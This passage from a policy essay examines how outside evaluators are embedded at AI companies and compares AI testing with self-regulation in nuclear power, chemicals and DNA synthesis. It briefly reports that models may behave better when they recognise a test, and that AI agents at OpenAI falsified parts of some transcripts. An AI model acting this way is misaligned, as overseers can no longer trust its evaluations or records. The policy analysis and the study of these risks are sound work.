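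A company can benefit from this without doing anything improper, by inviting back the evaluators that caused the least trouble. An evaluator that hopes to return therefore has a reason to soften its criticism. Companies have also wanted to decide when outside assessment is needed. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), described such assessment as a way to confirm safety claims "where appropriate".

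Access matters more now because tests of a finished model miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Evaluators need to work inside the company to study these problems properly.

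### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

If evaluators all ask for the same terms, a company gains less by looking for one whose terms it prefers. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes such terms. Its earlier standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and the forum says early adopters include METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. An evaluator can also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, so that readers can judge how much to rely on its findings.

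The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators appeared on 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's pledge. The signatories ask for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent. A company should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
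2. Each company should embed several evaluators with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
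4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them. Evaluators also need funding that will continue after such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including systems, data, offices and private conversations with employees. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

Embedding several evaluators does the most to limit the effect of choosing a lenient one, because its report would appear next to stricter ones. Secure funding may be the hardest condition to meet, since the letter does not name a funder.

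The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of several evaluators, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter asks companies to change their behaviour but does not commit signatories to refuse worse terms, so a signatory who accepts such terms loses at most some credibility.

Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the letter. Less than two months later, in November, Transluce accepted a pilot at OpenAI with access that, by its own account, was not comparable to an employee's. It published the restrictions in detail and hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027. Accepting may have been the right decision, but it also showed OpenAI that it could fail to meet the letter's conditions and still recruit an organisation whose leaders had signed it.

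### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to those conditions. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to a Ukrainian article that quotes the company's October announcement (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

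Anthropic gave up the right to block publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

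How Anthropic has used its powers is more informative than the powers themselves. Its earlier terms were stricter on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback. But the reviewers had worked solely from a risk report that Anthropic wrote, so they had little confidential information to reveal.

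METR saw much more information for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely gave its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

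Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader power than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The new terms may not yet have applied. Deeper access gave METR more to report, but it also increased the amount Anthropic could remove. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that the report's published conclusions still raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build better AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

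Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they do not make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A reader can accept a financial audit without seeing the invoices because accountants follow known rules. Evaluators have no equivalent rules yet, so other experts need the evidence to check their reasoning.

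### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their terms vary considerably.

Apollo Research has placed a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The team can examine selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

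Conversations with employees are more restricted. NPR reports that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must inform the company before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some checking is reasonable, since an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But the most damaging evidence at the 1972 core cooling hearings came from the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts, and the commission would have been very unlikely to confirm it.

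Transluce's pilot is shorter, at six weeks. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their unedited written reasoning. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish those requests and OpenAI's answers. It can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive an unredacted report.

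However, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. A board committee will know what Transluce found, but the public and other evaluators will not. This is a serious restriction because the main reason to embed evaluators is to study risks that arise before a model's release.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers so that they can make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting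 than to an outside check.

These are the main differences between the letter and the three agreements with the most detailed published terms:

| | Forum's letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as highly privileged staff | Roughly the same as the company's risk teams | Selected models, data and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
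| Talking to employees | Private and candid | Encouraged | Pre-approved employees, others through OpenAI | No right to it in the published terms |
| Permitted redactions | Five listed interests | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Findings and evidence | No company veto | Two reports | One report, on released models only |

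OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that the company has not yet fixed, but customers may have been using the model for weeks by the time the report appears.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter, Von Arx said, because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Nobody enforces a standard, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted them or explained why it did not.

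### Money, friends and a shared movement

Most of the evaluators have tried to avoid taking money from AI companies. METR relies on donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. It also refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct, but it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies it studies. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace. These policies are stricter than the Forum's letter, which allows companies to pay evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.

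Donors can also create conflicts of interest. AISI helps fund METR, which is expected to review AISI's July incident. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, so readers can expect the review to disclose this one.

Evaluators' personal ties have attracted more criticism than money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for their closeness to the companies and to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could be catastrophic. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also just left to work at METR.

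METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answers the charge about the investigation, but people will raise the question again if the same researcher works on METR's new assessments of OpenAI. Companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating their models.

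Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No". METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

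The two kinds of closeness would probably bias evaluators in opposite directions. People who expect a catastrophe may see too much danger in ambiguous evidence, while people whose friends work at the company may give it the benefit of the doubt. Choosing evaluators from different backgrounds helps with both problems. The letter's signatories range from Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which suggests that suitable people exist. Gyges's strongest point is that a company can end an agreement, and recruiting more widely would not prevent that. Anthropic announced its detailed terms a month after that criticism, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

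### What governments add

A government could make access harder to withdraw, but the American framework does little for private evaluators. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, led to voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities, which the White House finished designing in August. According to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees, and the thresholds are classified.

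Government testers can work with classified information about real attacks, which companies and nonprofits generally cannot. But outsiders cannot check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for money. These centres already have staff and secure facilities, though another reviewer would add time and expense.

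In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge lets them choose which ones. A White House official told Curi that the companies "need to come to a consensus on what they want", which suggests that the administration does not intend to write the terms itself.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a developer whose model may pose a systemic risk must have qualified independent evaluators test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. A public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days is one acceptable way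 to search.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms cover several of the Forum's demands and are backed by the European Commission's power to fine developers under the AI Act. But the code does not require employee-like access, and the developer still appoints the evaluators who test a model before its release.

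### A consortium and coordinated pausing

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2023) describes a field with too few kinds of evaluator, poorly distributed effort and perverse incentives. It proposes that an international body organise evaluations, with both developers and outside evaluators among its members. If such a body assigned evaluators to companies, no company could pick the most lenient. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models, without outside evaluators. Nuclear operators inspect one another in a similar way, but AI companies compete far more fiercely than electric utilities do.

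Evaluations could also lead developers to pause work together. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told of the failure and pause related work. Researchers then analyse the danger and put precautions in place, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or all hire one auditor and promise to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests. A law could also require them to pause.

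Embedded evaluators would make such a scheme easier to verify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the summer's incidents. Each company could make that decision alone, but a joint pause raises three difficulties.

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and good intentions may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. A narrow pause triggered by an independent auditor would be easier to defend than a private deal among competitors, and a pause required by law would be safer still. Evaluators face a similar risk if they jointly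 boycott companies that reject their terms. An open letter that leaves each evaluator free to decide avoids most of that risk, but it also lets signatories abandon the terms without penalty.

A consortium would also be an attractive target for spies because it would hold details of many companies' most dangerous models. Rivals would learn from even a short warning that a particular ability is achievable. Anthropic's redactions show how reluctant companies are to release anything that could help a competitor. A warning could include only the type of danger and the work to suspend, but developers might then doubt that the pause was necessary.

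A pause in training would hurt even developers whose own models had passed, and any company outside the scheme could keep working and win their customers. Without settled methods, developers would also dispute whether a model had failed. Evaluation needs skilled people, and Gyges doubts that METR has enough of them to oversee even one company. Pausing one type of test would cost developers much less than pausing training. In July, every developer using Irregular's faulty environment already had a reason to stop those tests and only needed to be told about the fault.

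## Why some safety rules last and others do not

Once the developers knew about the fault at Irregular, none of them had much to gain by continuing the tests. Most safety rules are harder to keep, because whoever takes a precaution bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit. An invented example shows how large that difference can be and what might reduce it.

### What an evaluator gains by skipping a safeguard

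Suppose safeguards cost an evaluator £100,000 a test, and skipping them adds a 1% chance of an accident. The accident would cost the evaluator £4 million in repairs, lawsuits and lost work. It would also cost each of ten other evaluators £2 million, because customers and governments would trust the whole field less.

An evaluator that skips the safeguards saves £100,000 and takes on an expected loss of £40,000 (1% of £4 million), which leaves it £60,000 better off. The ten others together face an expected loss of £200,000, so the group as a whole is £140,000 worse off.

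A penalty removes the temptation if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is more than £60,000. The penalty must therefore exceed £240,000 if inspectors find a quarter of all breaches, but only £80,000 if they find three quarters. Better inspection lets a group use milder penalties, which officials are less reluctant to impose.

No penalty is necessary if the safeguards cost less than £40,000, or if skipping them adds more than a 2.5% chance of an accident, because the evaluator's own expected loss from skipping them then exceeds their cost. Rare accidents are harder to take seriously because an evaluator that skipped the safeguards in ten tests would save £1 million and have about a 90% chance of no resulting accident. It could easily conclude that it had never needed them.

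A small evaluator might not have £4 million to lose. If losing £1 million would bankrupt it, its expected loss falls to £10,000, and with a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed £360,000. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can partly correct this by charging for the risk in advance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

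The example also leaves out the strangers whose computers an agent might attack. Their losses make the safeguards more worthwhile for society, but affect the evaluator's decision only if the strangers can sue or complain effectively.

### Six explanations

People who study these cases usually explain why a safety rule lasts by one or more of six conditions. The penalty for breaking a rule is larger when the state backs the rule or when its enforcers control something members need. Knowledgeable inspectors are more likely to detect violations. Members have a reason to care whether others comply if one member's violation would harm them all, and a small group is easier to organise. Revising the rule keeps the burden of its safeguards in proportion to the danger.

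| Explanation | Case that supports it best | Case that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| State backing | Peach Bottom, where INPO's warnings achieved little until the NRC closed the plant | US gain-of-function policies, which officials kept replacing |
| A shared loss from any member's accident | Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island | The same operators before it, when they already shared liability |
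| Few and identifiable members | IGSC, which five large DNA suppliers founded | The NIH Guidelines, which covered many scattered laboratories |
| Inspection by knowledgeable peers | Peach Bottom, where INPO traced the operators' behaviour to senior management | Davis-Besse, where the whole industry misjudged the danger |
| Control of something members need | Harvard Medical School, which set up an oversight committee to protect its grants | Gene therapy, where researchers failed to send NIH most of the required reports |
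| A procedure for revision | The NIH Guidelines, which NIH relaxed as evidence accumulated | The US guidance on DNA screening, which went 13 years without the regular reviews officials had promised |

Government backing explains how strongly rules are enforced better than it explains why they last. In these cases, agencies with legal powers, such as the NRC and the FDA, imposed the heaviest consequences. INPO also gets some of its authority from the NRC. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency has in effect delegated part of its oversight of training programmes to INPO. But a rule that depends on one administration's policy can disappear under the next, while IGSC kept its protocol going for 17 years, mostly without a binding government rule.

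The nuclear industry's history is close to a natural experiment on shared loss. Operators already shared liability before the Three Mile Island accident, but they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only afterwards. Trout points out that the shared payments, introduced by a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act, were due only after an accident. The prospect of a loss seems to have little effect on people until they have felt one.

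Shared loss can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built the reactor, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, according to Trout, and the case ended out of court.

Small groups find it easier to get started. Five suppliers with most of the market could agree on a protocol quickly, and each would notice if another left. However, the few dozen researchers who paused their influenza experiments were also a small group whose members were publicly known, and they wrote no lasting rule. A small group also has to keep up with new entrants. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reports that INPO accepted TerraPower in July. Three months earlier, most of the start-ups in a federal pilot programme had still not joined. TerraPower had begun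 building a plant in Wyoming in April, so it had more to lose from another company's accident than a start-up with only a design, and INPO had more to inspect.

The calculation above assumes that an inspector who looks at a breach will recognise it. Peer inspectors are less likely to do so when the whole industry shares a mistake, as at Davis-Besse, and their inspections are then worth less than calculated.

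Control over money or insurance works only if someone checks for breaches and is willing to use that control. Nobody at NIH checked whether gene therapy reports arrived, so the size of the possible penalty hardly mattered. Insurance alone has a mixed record. An ordinary insurer already covered nuclear operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island, and Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutual insurers such as NEIL are better at this work. One accident is weak evidence for that, especially since the earlier insurer made some effort to monitor its customers.

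Whether a rule lasts is most closely linked to whether it is revised. NIH and IGSC both kept updating their rules, and both sets of rules remained in use after the alarm that prompted them had faded. The screening guidance suggests that promising regular review is not enough unless somebody has the time and the duty to do it. The link between revision and survival is partly true by definition, though, because any rule that people still follow after decades in a fast-changing field must have changed too. Revision may therefore be a sign that people value a rule rather than the reason it survived.

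These cases cannot show how much each condition matters by itself, because there are few cases and INPO meets nearly all six conditions. Research on other kinds of self-regulation covers many more groups.

### What fisheries and forests add

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. Each user gains by taking a little more, and if everyone does so they ruin the resource. Many scholars had believed that only private ownership or government control could prevent this. Ostrom found communities that had managed it themselves for a long time, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight "design principles" that they tended to share:

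1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users benefit in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties depend on how serious the breach is and on its circumstances.
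6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups work within larger ones.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested these principles against 91 studies and coded 77 cases. Every principle was more common among the successes than among the failures, but the strength of the evidence varied. Among the cases with enough information, monitors answered to the users in 27 of 29 successes and 1 of 9 failures. The gap was smaller for simply having monitors, who were present in 32 of 35 successes and 10 of 28 failures. Graduated penalties had weaker support, appearing in 13 of 17 successes and 7 of 19 failures.

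The principle that benefits should be in proportion to contributions also had strong support. It was present in 11 of 12 successes and one of ten failures. INPO's members pay according to how many reactors they own. In DNA synthesis, by contrast, careful companies paid for screening that protected the reputation of companies that did none.

These are correlations, and causation can run the other way. Cox and colleagues describe research on 95 Indian forests that found worse conditions where villages had guards, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated. Some critics also think penalties are unnecessary in communities with strong social ties.

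Ostrom's principles need care when applied to dangerous experiments. Villagers who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch, but an agent that escapes from a test may harm outsiders before it harms the evaluators. Monitors who answer only to evaluators would protect the evaluators' interests, which may differ from those of outsiders. Ostrom's seventh principle also requires only that governments leave the users' rules alone, and the nuclear operators seem to have needed more than that from the NRC.

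### Responsible Care: a good name without an inspector

Companies in an industry share a reputation, and any one of them can damage it for all. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how accidents at one American chemical company affected the share prices of others over the next five days. An average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value before Bhopal and about 1.1% after it.

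In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to accept. The practices covered areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning, but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and reported on their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never used its power to expel a member.

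*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether such a programme can work without penalties. The study used the government's inventory of toxic releases to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They rated how dirty or clean each plant was by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

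Companies that polluted more than others of their type were more likely to join the programme. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, by a small but statistically significant margin. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which compares each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant. But that method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme slowed members' improvement, but good evidence against the claim that it sped it up. The industry's total toxic releases, weighted for toxicity, fell by almost half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report progress even if it had improved no more than other companies.

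Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, names two problems that self-regulation programmes face besides free riding. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join to gain a good reputation, and moral hazard occurs when members reduce their efforts once they have it.

Later research covering more years estimated that membership increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. A companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3%. Matching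 members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 a year for every 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Self-interest may explain the contrast. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. An AI agent's attack on a stranger's website is more like pollution because it mostly harms outsiders, and the evaluator may not even learn that it has happened.

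The association tried to add outside checks. From 1996, people from other chemical companies reviewed each member's procedures, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, note that these reviews were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. In 1992, a campaign group had telephoned 192 member plants to ask about policies that the programme required them to make public. When it repeated the exercise in 1998, two years into the reviews, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

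From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor every three years. This should have been a good test of the view that self-regulation fails for lack of outside inspection. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

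One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, and a company can record its pollution well and still pollute heavily. By 2002, government regulation had also come to require much of what the programme did, so certification had less to add. Li and colleagues suggested in 2014 that members may already have been doing what was in their own interest to prevent accidents.

King and Lenox had proposed that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". The certificates brought in outsiders but did not clearly bring penalties. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King lists coercive power, impartial evaluation and a forum for changing the rules among the features of effective programmes.

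Responsible Care did help the industry in other ways. Barnett and King found that once it began, an accident at one company had a negligible effect on the share prices of others. Companies outside the programme gained as much protection as members, which made it easy to free-ride. Investors may have had good reason to react more calmly, since members told their neighbours more about their plants and helped one another in emergencies. But if an accident at one company no longer lowers the share prices of others, companies have less reason to police one another.

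*Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members also had fewer planned government safety inspections. The total chance of an inspection did not fall, because officials also inspect for other reasons, such as complaints. Planned visits matter because they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem first. The NRC's chairman has similarly cited the nuclear industry's safety culture to support having fewer federal inspections. If a private programme has no proven effect, reducing planned inspections because of it leaves the public with less protection than before.

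### How far the comparison with AI testing holds

Researchers often borrow from nuclear power when they write about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" about building on methods nuclear regulators have already tried. But AI evaluators differ from the people in the older cases in at least four important ways.

Evaluators depend on the companies whose models they test. INPO is also funded by its members, but a utility, unlike an AI company, cannot choose a more lenient inspector. This dependence can be useful for containment rules, because a developer can refuse to hand over a model until the evaluator accepts certain safeguards, much as federal grantees will soon have to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. This helps only if the developer cares more about containment than about getting results quickly.

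When evaluators judge the developer itself, their dependence on it is a weakness. A government could reduce that dependence by requiring the evaluation and choosing or approving the evaluators. Governments have tried this outside AI, and McAllister examined eight third-party verification programmes set up by six US federal agencies. The experience of Responsible Care suggests that the government would also have to specify what the evaluators must measure.

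AI models change much faster than reactors, so rules for testing them can go out of date sooner. NIH took two and a half years to make the first major revision of its Guidelines. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time. This is less of a problem for rules that stay useful for longer. For example, a rule about who must approve internet access can stay the same while the approved settings change. Software companies can also repair a shared defence within months, as the makers of DNA screening tools did.

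The historical comparison has a further problem, which this reply does not answer. NIH mostly loosened its rules, which scientists were glad to accept, whereas rules for more capable agents would probably have to become stricter and more expensive. IGSC tightened its protocol several times, so rules can become stricter without a disaster, but its latest changes partly followed new government rules.

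An evaluator can also test an agent on rented computers without telling anyone, whereas a utility cannot hide a nuclear plant. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international inspection can work even though software is intangible, because training an advanced model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. This is a good argument for training, but it applies poorly to testing, which needs far less of both.

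Developers control access to their unreleased models and can require records of each run. Those records can make tests easier to investigate than laboratory work. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 past runs in a few days, while NIH had to rely on people's memories and on reports that often never came. The records are imperfect, since AI agents at OpenAI falsified parts of some transcripts. Developers also cannot require records for models that anyone can download.

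Finally, AI companies and evaluators work in several countries, and no single regulator can close them all down. American utilities had one regulator and mostly did not compete for customers. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO and the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators now also deal with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, and with some in China. INPO has only 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, so inspection across borders does not require a huge organisation. However, these operators are not rivals in the way American and Chinese AI companies are, and the NRC cannot close a foreign plant whose owner ignores a warning.

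Governments would also have to agree that the danger is serious enough to justify sharing information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* finds strong agreement among the main states that advanced AI could threaten national security, but concedes that scientists have not reached a consensus about future models. Agreement on the threat may not lead to cooperation, because a state that believes AI is vital to its security has a strong reason to keep its tests secret. Biologists in many countries observed the pause of 1974 without a treaty, but they gave up only a few experiments for seven months, and none of their governments yet saw the work as a contest with a rival.
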